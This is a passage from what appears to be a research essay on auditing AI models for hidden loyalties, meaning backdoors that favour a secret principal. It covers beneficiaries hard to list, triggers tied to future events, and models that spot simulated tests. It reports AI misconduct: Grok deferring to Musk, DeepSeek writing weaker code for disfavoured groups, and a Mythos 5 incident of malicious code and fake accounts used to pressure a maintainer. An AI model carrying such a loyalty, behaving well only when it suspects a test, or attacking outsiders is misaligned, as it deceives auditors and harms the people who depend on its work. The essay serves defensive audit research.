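These replies work best when the attacker and the beneficiary are the same person. They work much less well for a state with covert insiders at an AI company, which might want to help a junior official it has secretly recruited in another country's defence ministry. The insiders have the access needed to plant the loyalty, the official can use the advantage, and the model can learn who the official is from the staff files it works on. Auditors might test for loyalty to every leader of the attacking state and see only fair answers, because the model favours the official rather than the state. If the ministry has 50,000 staff, testing for loyalty to each of them with 20 runs of a single scenario would take a million runs.

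Posing as the principal, as in the "I am X" test, doesn't help if the real beneficiary is missing from the list, because auditors need to know whom to impersonate. If the model recognises its principal by a password, it may serve anyone who types it, in which case auditors have no name to list.

A front company receives the advantage under a name that outsiders wouldn't recognize. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) describes a leak about Department 40, a cyber espionage unit of about 60 people within Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The unit's head was also chief executive of one front company, and his wife ran another. An auditor worried about Iran would have listed the Guard's commanders but could hardly have listed those two companies before the leak.

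A front company still benefits someone identifiable. Auditors can test for loyalty to that beneficiary if the model links the front to it, because a model loyal to the Guard should also favour the Guard in tests that never mention the company. Those tests would miss a model that has learned to favour only the company's name. Suppose the procurement model recommends a small engineering consultancy whenever a ministry needs someone to write the technical requirements for a new radar. Company A secretly owns the consultancy, which writes requirements that only A's radar can meet. When the auditor swaps A for C in the tender itself, the model's behaviour doesn't change, because it treats A fairly there.

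She could find the consultancy without knowing its owner if she took the names to test from the ministry's own records. Testing 3,000 past suppliers 20 times each would take 60,000 runs for one scenario, three times as many as the earlier sweep of 25 principals in 40 situations. About 150 suppliers would look unusual by chance, so she would have to retest the unusual ones. She could then investigate who owned the few firms that still did suspiciously well.

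People who become important only later are probably a smaller gap in the list. A town mayor who will be president in 15 years cannot do much with a loyal model today, and an attacker would have to predict the mayor's rise. Auditors can keep a copy of the model and test it again as new people become powerful, though this would be too late if the model had already passed its loyalty on to a successor. A junior engineer who expects to run the AI company one day is a more realistic case, but is already on the longer list.

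### Offices, groups and causes

A loyalty to the presidency and a loyalty to President Smith look the same while Smith is in office. To tell them apart, an auditor has to vary the person and the office separately.

| Who appears in the scenario | If the model is loyal to Smith | If the model is loyal to the office |
|---|---|---|
| Smith as president | Bias | Bias |
| Smith after leaving office | Bias | No bias |
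| Jones as president | No bias | Bias |
| Jones as a private citizen | No bias | No bias |

An auditor who worked through a list of names without mentioning anyone's job could miss a loyalty to the office of president. She also has to state in each scenario who the president is, because the model's training may have ended before the last election.

A fair model has good reason to treat a president differently from a private citizen. For example, a president can lawfully order a military exercise. The auditor should therefore test the model on decisions where the office deserves no special treatment, such as whether a summary of a corruption inquiry should include the evidence against the president.

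If the beneficiary is a group, such as a political party or the former officers of one regiment, testing a single member may show very little. Twenty runs would be too few to distinguish a ten-point bias from noise, but pooling 20 runs for each of 40 members and 40 outsiders would make the bias clear. The auditor has to sort the names by the right group, though. If she sorted the same 80 people by home region, she might not see the bias.

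Loyalty to a cause is harder still to detect, because there is no name to swap. Suppose the model favours strict limits on foreign components in military radar, which would hurt B and leave A untouched. The model needs no information about A to do this, so the reply that it must be able to identify its principal fails here. An auditor could check whether it favours equally strict limits in other industries. Even if it didn't, many people support the radar limits for honest reasons, and she would struggle to connect the bias to A. A drawback for the attacker is that a model with no information about A would keep supporting the limits even after A bought a foreign supplier.

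### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Two cases from models in public use help show the difference between knowing whom a hidden loyalty would benefit and knowing which situations it would target. There is no evidence that anyone planted a loyalty in either model, and both cases have more ordinary explanations.

In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok's visible reasoning included a search of Musk's posts on X, and it answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

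The behaviour depended on the subject and the wording. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes tests by the news agency AFP, in which Grok consulted Musk's posts about colonising Mars and about the New York mayoral election but in most cases did not cite him. When Willison asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok exceeded the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side. These were only a few runs, and the results varied even with the original wording. For one user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and chose "Palestine".

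Asking the model about its instructions didn't help, because it replied to AFP that consulting Musk was "not a default or mandated step". Its system prompt, its developer's standing instructions, didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to find sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it consulted his views when asked for an opinion. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later and added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

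On that explanation, it is unclear whether the model was deferring to Musk, to the company or to whoever owned it. An auditor could have tested this by telling the model that xAI had a new owner and watching whose posts it looked up. The explanation also makes a bias towards an obvious name weaker evidence of a deliberate plot, because a model can come to defer to its maker's owner by accident. If a model kept consulting someone less obvious, such as a deputy director of defence procurement, there would be few innocent explanations.

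Musk would have been at or near the top of any list of principals for Grok. But auditors would not have known from such a list to ask "who do you support", and the favouritism later appeared in answers to other questions. In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Leonardo da Vinci, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James*. The Independent reports that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", which would mean that users had worded their questions to draw out absurd praise. Whether or not he was right, auditors who had only repeated July's political questions would not have seen this favouritism.

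An October 2026 test shows how easily researchers can cover a subject once they have chosen it. The design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections, and insisted that they name one candidate per race. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The pattern weakened but mostly held in districts that heavily favored the other party. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

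Tests that swapped Musk's name for another executive's would have missed this pattern, because the answers favoured a party. The pattern is also not evidence of a hidden loyalty to that party. Grok often found conservative voter guides in its searches, and Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access Grok declined to choose 27 times out of 30, so the sources may explain much of its behaviour. The researchers also noticed that some of Grok's requests included extra instructions, whose contents they could not see. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

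### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

Grok's deference to Musk appeared in its opinions, where an auditor would naturally look, but a bias in DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, appeared in the code it wrote.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested AI models on 50 coding tasks. The researchers added an irrelevant phrase to the model's instructions saying whom the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, including one with no added phrase, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A separate AI model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's scores for 85 of the answers.

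DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In one example, its code to handle payments for a Tibetan financial institution was invalid and had secret values written directly into it, yet the model told the user that it had followed PayPal's best practices. It also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

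Uren suspects that CrowdStrike chose an unusually bad result, because it published a rate only for that combination of setting and place. This suspicion has some statistical support. Each version produced 250 answers, so the Tibetan control system had 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the answers are independent, that gap is only a little over twice its standard error, and one or two of the 120 altered versions would show an increase that large by chance.

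The evidence for the wider pattern is probably stronger. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and its list of phrases fits a design that combined each topic with 12 settings. That would give about 3,000 answers for each political phrase, enough to detect a change of about three percentage points.

It is less clear who benefits. Earlier results from the same research included a larger effect for the Islamic State, which many governments besides China's oppose. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong Tibet and Taiwan queries* reports that over 42% of responses for that group contained insecure code, against about 23% for standard requests, and that the model refused 61% of requests for the group. The model may write worse code for anyone its training associates with wrongdoing. This would fit CrowdStrike's suggestion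 of emergent misalignment, in which training the model to follow the Communist Party's line accidentally taught it to behave badly when certain groups came up. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions another possibility, that the model learned from poorer code written in some regions. Two later studies make it less likely that just any added context would have had the same effect. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, asked models for code in eight industries, including nuclear power and banking. Automated scanners flagged 11.4% of these programs and 14.0% of those written for neutral requests, a difference small enough to be chance. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, varied the user's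 nationality, gender and experience across more than 35,000 programs and found no systematic pattern in security flaws. But neither study tested politically sensitive groups, and *SecDrift*'s scanners missed flaws in 24 of 90 programs checked by hand.

An auditor worried about loyalty to China's leaders would quickly have thought of Tibet and Falun Gong. CrowdStrike calls the political biases "to some extent" easy to anticipate. But the auditor would probably have asked the model about history, protest and independence, not payment software. Some people had worried about code, but "largely without evidence", Helen Toner of Georgetown University said, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek research suggests*.

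### Sweeping around a known beneficiary

CrowdStrike combined a chosen theme with many ordinary tasks, so it did not have to predict that payment software for a Tibetan bank would be a problem. A sweep of that size would take an auditor 30,250 prompts if she already knew the principal. If she did not, she would need about 756,000 prompts to cover each of Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals, or about 60 million to cover 2,000 principals. Knowing the principal would let her use the prompts she saved to test more kinds of work, including kinds in which she saw no particular reason to expect favouritism.

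Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, ran a similarly broad test on a single graphics card. They gave models 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries, covering 28 pairs of countries and three languages, and asked both which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less so. They tested models from seven developers before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into a chat assistant. In six of the seven cases, the shift after post-training was the one you would guess from the developer's home country. Chinese companies' models favoured China more, and Western companies' models favoured it less. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of siding with China to the equivalent of 95%. The other shifts were smaller, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

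Even with an obvious beneficiary, the language of the question could change the result. The model from Mistral, a French company, sided with France at odds equivalent to about 19% in English and 61% in French. The English figure is unreliable because the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers. Still, an auditor who tested for a bias towards France only in English would have seen no sign of one. Adding French and Chinese tripled the number of prompts, which is little extra work for one country but a lot for a list of 2,000 names.

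## Whether tests can stand in for events that have not happened

An auditor can translate a test into French or Chinese right away, but she has no real documents from after an election that hasn't happened. Suppose the procurement model treats Company B fairly until a particular party wins the next general election, then marks it down in every radar tender. The ministry's real tenders all date from before the election, so the model will write a fair memo about each of them. To see the loyalty, the auditor has to invent a tender from after the election.

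How well an invented tender works depends on the event. An auditor can imagine an election result or a war and write it into a file. She can imagine some other events but cannot fake them, because the model could check whether they had happened. She will not think of some events at all, because nobody will foresee them.

### Elections, wars and other events that auditors can write up

To simulate the election, the auditor dates the tender file a month after the vote, names a new defence minister and mentions a larger budget in the cover letter. She writes a second version in which the other party won. She then runs both versions with Company A as a bidder and again with Company C in its place. If A does better than C after only one of the two results, the election result is affecting the advice.

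Many such events, including elections, the end of a chief executive's term and the expiry of a treaty, have known dates and few possible outcomes. But repeating the earlier sweep of 20,000 runs for each outcome of thirty two-outcome events would take 1.2 million runs, so auditors would have to test each event only with the principals and decisions it affects.

Telling the model to imagine a later date probably isn't enough. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that models asked to ignore events after a certain day revealed more later knowledge when the prompt began "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when it told them to use only information available before that day. Those tests moved the date back rather than forward, but they suggest that a model may not reason consistently from a date just because the prompt states it. A file full of letters, invoices and names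 from after the election should work better.

A loyalty might also be triggered by any news that the model has never seen, rather than by a particular event. Price, Panickssery and colleagues studied this condition in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). To check whether the language models of the time could tell past events from future ones, they first used probes on the models' activations, which separated the two with 90% accuracy. They then built models with a hidden behaviour that appeared when the prompt contained news headlines from after the training data ended.

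Further training on helpful, harmless and honest answers effectively removed this behaviour but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers. The gap was smaller in the larger model tested. The paper presents these results as early evidence that standard safety training was enough for models of that size. The finding offers little reassurance now, because today's leading models are far larger and none of the test models was loyal to anyone.

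The researchers also found that shifting the model's internal representation of the date changed how often the hidden behaviour appeared. This result may be more useful to auditors, because an auditor with access to a model's internals could try the same shift on an ordinary tender instead of having to write a convincing file from 2029.

She can also test for this condition without inventing anything. Companies usually release a model some months after its training data end, so this week's newspapers cover events that the data do not include. A loyalty triggered by any unfamiliar news would probably activate during an audit that used them. However, *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the end of a model's training data often differs considerably from its release date, and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. The auditor should therefore use news from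 well after the latest of these dates.

### A number that nobody can factor

The standard example of an event auditors can imagine but not fake comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who described a model that behaves well until its input contains the solution to a hard mathematical puzzle, such as the factors of RSA-2048, and badly after that.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a list that a security company published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and factoring it means finding them. It takes some searching to find that 3,233 is 53 times 61, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. For RSA-2048, the search is far beyond any known computer, but checking an answer would still take a fraction of a second.

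An auditor could know exactly what triggers Christiano's model and still be unable to trigger it. If she gives it two made-up factors, the model can detect that they are wrong by multiplying them.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found with Claude on 19 September. The previous public factoring record had lasted only 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048, which has 2,048 bits, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the best conventional method. It attributes the 2026 records to faster engineering, not to a mathematical breakthrough.

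A loyalty triggered by the factoring of RSA-2048 is easier to test for if the model doesn't check the factors by multiplying them. A language model without a calculator cannot reliably multiply two 309-digit numbers. If it relied on a news report instead, an auditor could write a fake one, and the event would be no harder to simulate than an election. Auditors could simulate most events that matter to a principal in the same way. For example, a model that drafts memos would learn of a war from documents, which an auditor can forge.

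If the model does check, an auditor with access to its weights could try to alter it so that it behaves as though it had seen the right factors, but she may not find any single part of the model to alter. She could also raise a false alarm. A fair model that can predict what a disloyal one would do already contains much of what disloyal behaviour requires, so a large enough change might make it behave disloyally. Even if she found a harmful rule in the model, she might not be able to tell whether its condition could ever be met.

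### Events that nobody has thought of

Unforeseen events matter most when a loyalty relies on the model's judgement, because the model can then respond to events nobody planned for. But auditors can test that judgement. A would probably gain from an event's effect on procurement rather than from the event itself, for example if the ministry suspends competitive bidding and buys radar within a week. An auditor can create the same conditions in a test by inventing a volcanic eruption, a satellite failure or a border closure. If the model favours A whenever the usual rules lapse, any of the three should reveal it, so she does not need to guess which emergency will actually happen.

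These substitutes work only if the model responds to the real event as it does to the invented ones. Nobody seems to have measured how often it does. One way to find out would be to run the experiments Davidson proposed for Forethought, in which neither side fully knows where the model will be used. Researchers could also have an automated auditor whose training data ended in 2024 write scenarios for the years ahead, then check whether those scenarios expose test models whose hidden behaviour depends on events of 2025 and 2026.

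### When the model suspects a test

An event that is easy to imagine may still be hard to stage convincingly. If a test involves a defence minister appointed after a future election, a model that can search the web will look up the minister and find that the election hasn't taken place. The auditor then has to supply false search results and false pages for them to link to. If the model realises it is being tested, it may not act on a hidden loyalty.

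The UK AI Security Institute had to simulate the setting of a real incident in order to replay it. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network connected to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, testers who ran the exercise only five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

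The Mythos 5 incident is relevant here because investigators can seldom compare a real event with a staged copy of it, though nothing suggests that Mythos 5 was loyal to anyone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a summary of the model's own work to restart it just before it submitted the malicious code. Another AI system, with no internet access, made up the responses to everything the model did next. Because Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas" during the original incident, as if they were part of the exercise, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

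The edits changed the model's answers without stopping its attacks. When the researchers stopped to ask, Mythos 5 needed about four edits, on average, before it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

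Asking the procurement model how it would treat B after the election takes seconds, far less time than the hours needed to build a believable file from after the election, but its answer may not match what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Even so, an auditor should watch the model do the work rather than rely on its forecast.

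The researchers also left GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, out of the replay because it recognised the simulation so often that they did not trust the results. They included it in a second experiment, in which eight models worked through 100 invented hacking exercises. In 89% of its runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated. The figure was 24% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model. Future models may therefore recognise simulations that work on current ones.

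Some of the models closely checked whether their surroundings were real. In one run, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of what appeared to be the code-sharing site GitHub and concluded that the site must be real because no simulation could have a genuine certificate. In another, it decided that the whole site was fake, including the certificate. An auditor who stages an election to test a model has to expect it to examine the staged news coverage just as closely.

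Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two suspicions that distort a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, and so look worse than it is, while a model that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the 100 exercises, but its reasoning mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of samples. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never tried to deliver malicious code. But the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether they were better behaved or only warier.

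Matched controls help a loyalty audit with the first kind of distortion, because a model that becomes careless when nothing seems real should be as careless about C as about A. They don't help with the second, because a loyal model on its best behaviour will treat everyone fairly.

Reading the model's reasoning reveals only some of its suspicions that it is being tested. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said it was at least partly a test of its conduct 45% of the time, although it had almost never raised the possibility while working. It may have worked this out only because someone asked, but an auditor still cannot take silence as proof that the model believed her election was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation, but there is no equivalent rule that makes good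 behaviour reassuring.

### Cars that recognised the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in the United States for years because their software detected the tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect the official procedure, in which a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory. The car ran its emission controls fully during the test and less effectively on the road, where the agency put its emissions of nitrogen oxides at 10 to 40 times the permitted level, depending on the type of driving.

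Laboratory tests alone had not revealed this. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, and published the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had met the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre on laboratory rollers. On the road, the Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the Passat by a factor of 5 to 20, depending on the route.

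Volkswagen blamed the high emissions on technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, then tested repaired cars on the road and in the laboratory, where it ran one part of the official test cycle repeatedly. The high emissions persisted, and none of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for them. The company admitted to using the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation.

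The investigators did not have to know which cues the software used, because they measured the cars where the cues were absent and later changed a familiar test in a way its designers had not planned for. Auditors of AI models can do something similar by measuring how a model handles real work, or by altering a standard scenario until it no longer looks standard.

But regulators could measure a car's emissions with an instrument and compare them with a legal limit, while an auditor has no instrument that measures how unfair a memo is to B. The auditor also has to wait for the election, whereas the researchers could find ordinary roads on any day.

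### Repeating the audit as events unfold

Once the election has happened, the auditor no longer has to fake it. She can build her tests from real letters and budgets and the actual minister's name, and a model that searches the web will find that these details are true. Likewise, no auditor could have shown a model the factors of RSA-896 until 19 September 2026, but anyone can now copy them from Weis's page.

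Auditors therefore need to repeat an audit even if nobody has changed the model. They could keep their scenarios ready and rerun the relevant ones after each important event, with the real details filled in. Repeating the full sweep of 25 principals in 40 situations every month would take 240,000 runs a year. A rerun after an election, limited to the principals and decisions the election affects, would take far fewer.

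The weakness is the delay between the event and the rerun. If the new government awards the radar contract in its first week, an audit in its second month comes too late. Auditors can shorten the gap by testing the model on a staged version of the event beforehand, which may reveal a loyalty if the model treats it as real. A ministry could also keep the model out of its most consequential decisions until auditors have tested it under the new circumstances.

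Fixing what each audit finds may not remove the underlying problem. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that answered multiple-choice questions labelled with some years and refused the same kind of question labelled with later years. Retraining on questions labelled 2025 fixed its behaviour for that year, and retraining on 2026 did the same for 2026. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, so anyone who tested it only on years that had already arrived would have approved it after each round of retraining. The researchers designed the model to show that this can happen, using explicit labels that no real task would have, so the result doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

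Audits also go out of date as models improve. In January 2026, Davidson thought behavioural testing could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day, but that this might change as models became better at hiding secrets. The institute's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that a method that worked on one generation of models needs checking again on the next.

An audit report should give the date of the latest real news used in the tests, list the future events the auditors staged, and record how often the model showed signs of detecting a test. If a March audit tested only one of two possible election results, an official who reads the report in November can check whether that was the actual result.

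## Whether attackers must foresee the situations too

An official who reads a March audit in November knows things that neither the auditors nor whoever planted the loyalty knew. Attackers usually have to decide what a model will respond to before it goes into use, and they can't easily change it later. Suppose the person who made the procurement model loyal to Company A expected A and B to compete for the next big radar contract. Two years later, the ministry puts all its radars into a single air-defence contract, and B joins as a subcontractor to Company D instead of bidding under its own name. The model is never given a tender in which A competes with B, so it writes a fair memo and A loses.

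If the number of possible triggers is unlimited, an attacker can always choose a condition that auditors haven't listed. But the condition also has to hold when the important decision comes, and attackers can't predict the future any more than auditors can. Their one advantage is that they may know the principal's plans. For example, a government that intends to start a war in two years can prepare a model for that war.

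### Narrow conditions, broad judgement and passwords

A narrow condition seldom holds, so it is hard for auditors to find, but it also may not hold in the decision the attacker cares about. Adding an arbitrary cue makes both problems worse. If the model marks B down only when the buyer misspells "procurement", A will get no help unless the official who writes the decisive cover letter makes that mistake.

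A judgement-based loyalty handles surprises much better. A model that understood A's business would infer that A wanted the air-defence contract, whoever made the rival bid. It would also find hundreds of smaller chances to help A, and taking any of them could expose it. Suppose it slants 500 memos over two years and readers have an independent 1% chance of noticing each one. The chance that none is noticed is under 1%. If it slants only 50 of them, that chance rises to about 60%, but a model that chooses the 50 without information on which contracts matter most will probably miss the decisive one.

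A slight bias in a model in public use can be easy to measure if it appears often enough. *Corporate Loyalty* estimates that Grok 4.20 played down stories critical of xAI more than stories about other companies, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. A reader would not notice a difference that small in one answer, but the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.16 to 0.21. There is no evidence that anyone planted this bias, and the researchers knew which companies to compare.

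A model with good judgement could avoid most of this exposure by ignoring small opportunities and waiting for a large one. It would then have to recognise the large one and tell it apart from an auditor's imitation. The auditor will catch the model if it is eager enough to act in a staged tender, but a model that is too cautious may treat the real tender as another test.

An attacker who uses a password doesn't have to predict the decision, but someone has to give the model the password at the right time. A could include it in its own bid, but A submits nothing when officials ask the model whether the ministry needs new radars at all. In the scenario Davidson describes for Forethought, an insider adds the password to a code base or to the model's standing instructions. The attacker then has to foresee whether that insider will still have access when the model is consulted, perhaps years after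 the training.

The need to deliver a password also gives defenders an opportunity. Davidson points out that they can trust the model's output when the password is absent, and asks how they could use this. He also suggests looking for unusual activity inside the model while it is in use, because the password might be in its input only then. A ministry could have separate software reword every bid before the model reads it. This would probably destroy a password that is an arbitrary string, but it wouldn't stop a loyalty that relies on judgement instead of a password.

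### An experiment with surprises for both sides

Davidson wants experiments in which one team plants a loyalty and another tries to detect it. The attackers win only if the model escapes detection and then does something undesirable in use. For loyalties without a password, he wants the situations the model meets in use to be partly unknown to both teams.

Most existing experiments leave out the attackers' uncertainty about which situations will arise. The same researchers choose the activation condition and write the conversations that test the loyalty, so the condition always holds when they need it to. This is a reasonable way to check that a loyalty exists, but it can't show whether the condition would hold in a decision the researchers hadn't thought of.

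Giving only one team full knowledge of the later situations would distort the result. If only the attackers knew that A would face D in an air-defence tender, they could write that tender into the condition and leave everything else unchanged. If only the auditors knew, they could test only that tender. If neither team knew anything about the later situations, the experiment would be unrealistic, since anyone can guess that a defence ministry will buy weapons.

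Davidson doesn't specify how to run such an experiment, but one version might go as follows. A referee writes 200 decisions that a ministry could face, shows 50 to both teams and hides the other 150, a few of which are consequential. The attackers build their model, and the auditors examine it and approve or reject it. The referee then runs every approved model on the 150 hidden decisions, with matched controls for the principal. The attackers win if an approved model helps A in one of the consequential decisions.

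Under this scoring, attackers lose if their loyalty escapes the audit but then misses every important decision, whereas an ordinary audit experiment would count that as a defeat for the auditors. Researchers could also compare narrow loyalties with broad ones. If the narrow ones mostly missed the important decisions and the auditors caught most of the broad ones, attackers would face a dilemma. If broad loyalties passed the audit and then acted at the right moment, the case for listing situations would be much weaker.

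The referee's imagination is a limitation, because two teams with similar backgrounds might guess most of the hidden decisions. Real documents written after both teams had finished their work would be a better source of decisions. Nobody seems to have published results from such an experiment.

### The same loyalty in unfamiliar conversations

Lamerton and Roger's experiments give some idea of how a loyalty behaves outside the conversations its builders prepared. A different AI model wrote the test conversations, with kinds of user, writing styles and patterns of escalation that weren't in the training data. The three main models still acted loyally about 70% of the time, and the three trained on diluted data about 60%.

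The diluted models acted loyally in only three of 300 conversations (1%) with the automated auditor Petri, compared with about 60% of the prepared conversations. This comparison exaggerates the drop, because Petri had both the politician's identity and the activation condition in only 60 of its conversations. All three loyal cases came from those 60, a rate of 5%.

The 60% is probably a little high too. It came from an AI judge, and Lamerton and Roger agreed with 12 of the 14 positive verdicts on such conversations that they checked by hand. But even with so few Petri conversations, the true rate in them is unlikely to exceed about 14%, so most of the gap is real.

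The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained worked well in their own tests but hardly at all when another system, Petri, played the user. They think their training produced an especially narrow behaviour, and that a well-resourced attacker could fix this. Petri may also have been unconvincing as an angry supporter, and the loyalty is meant to activate only when the situation seems real. Even so, the loyalty might have worked just as poorly with real supporters.

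This sort of unreliability can hurt an attacker more than an auditor. If a loyalty acts in 5% of the right situations and the attacker needs it in one particular decision, it has a 95% chance of failing. An auditor who has found the right kind of situation can repeat it, and 60 runs would give her about a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once. The auditor's advantage disappears if the principal gains from many small acts. In 10,000 conversations with angry supporters, a 5% rate would still mean about 500 in which the model encouraged violence or sabotage.

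### When the auditor's guess is close but wrong

Lamerton and Roger's main training data included conversations in which the model should refuse, either because the user wasn't an extremist or because the user supported another politician. To measure the effect of these negative examples, they trained one 7B model without them. That model acted loyally in many conversations where they hadn't intended it to.

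| Conversation | Loyal behaviour in the 7B model without negative examples |
|---|---|
| Extremist who wants to help the politician | 77% of 200 |
| Extremist who opposes the politician | 39% of 100 |
| Extremist who supports a different politician | 19% of 100 |
| User without extreme views | 5% of 100 |

The model correctly held back in 81% of conversations involving the wrong politician (its principal selectivity), compared with 100% for the 7B model trained with negative examples. It wrongly acted for one politician similar to its principal in 9 of 17 conversations, but for the least affected politician in none of 11.

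Suppose an auditor lists 25 politicians, and the list includes someone similar to the real principal but not the principal. If the model acts for that similar person about half the time, 20 conversations would produce around ten loyal-looking answers. Even at the average rate of 19%, she would have a 98.5% chance of seeing at least one. She could then test other politicians with similar views or supporters, and keep looking for people more like those with the highest rates. She would probably have learned nothing from the same wrong guess with the 7B model, which is more selective.

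She would still need matched controls. The samples for individual politicians are also small. For the politician with 9 out of 17, the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 74%.

The 39% rate for the politician's opponents would help an auditor who had the right name but had misunderstood the loyalty. She would learn that the loyalty involved this politician, though not necessarily whether the model favored or opposed him. Lamerton and Roger suggest the model had learned to respond to extreme content about the politician in general, rather than specifically to content that would help him. An attacker would hardly want a loyal model that also encouraged its principal's opponents.

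If attackers must give up some concealment to gain readiness, the less selective model should have acted more reliably in the right situations. It acted in 77% of the prepared conversations, compared with 69.5% for the selective 7B model, and in 14 of 20 Petri conversations, compared with 10 of 20. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance.

### Conditions absent from the training data

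Attackers may not need to foresee every situation if models extend what they learn to new ones. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) reported examples of this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. After training on outdated names for birds, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model learned the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, it adopted the opposite goals, those of the murderous Terminator from the first film.

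The researchers call the second case an inductive backdoor, because the model inferred both the trigger and the response from its existing knowledge. A model loyal to A might similarly extend its loyalty from radar tenders to the air-defence contract. That would weaken the attacker's dilemma, since the attacker could prepare for a few situations and the model would generalize to others.

However, neither model was loyal to anyone, and an attacker who relies on such extensions can't be sure which situations the loyalty will reach. It might appear in the decisive contract, in an auditor's routine test or in both. Dubiński and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning taught broad misalignment by default, rather than misalignment confined to one subject. If loyalties generalize the same way, spillover will be common unless attackers work to prevent it. The diluted models tested with Petri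 suggest the opposite, because their loyalty hardly extended beyond familiar conversations.

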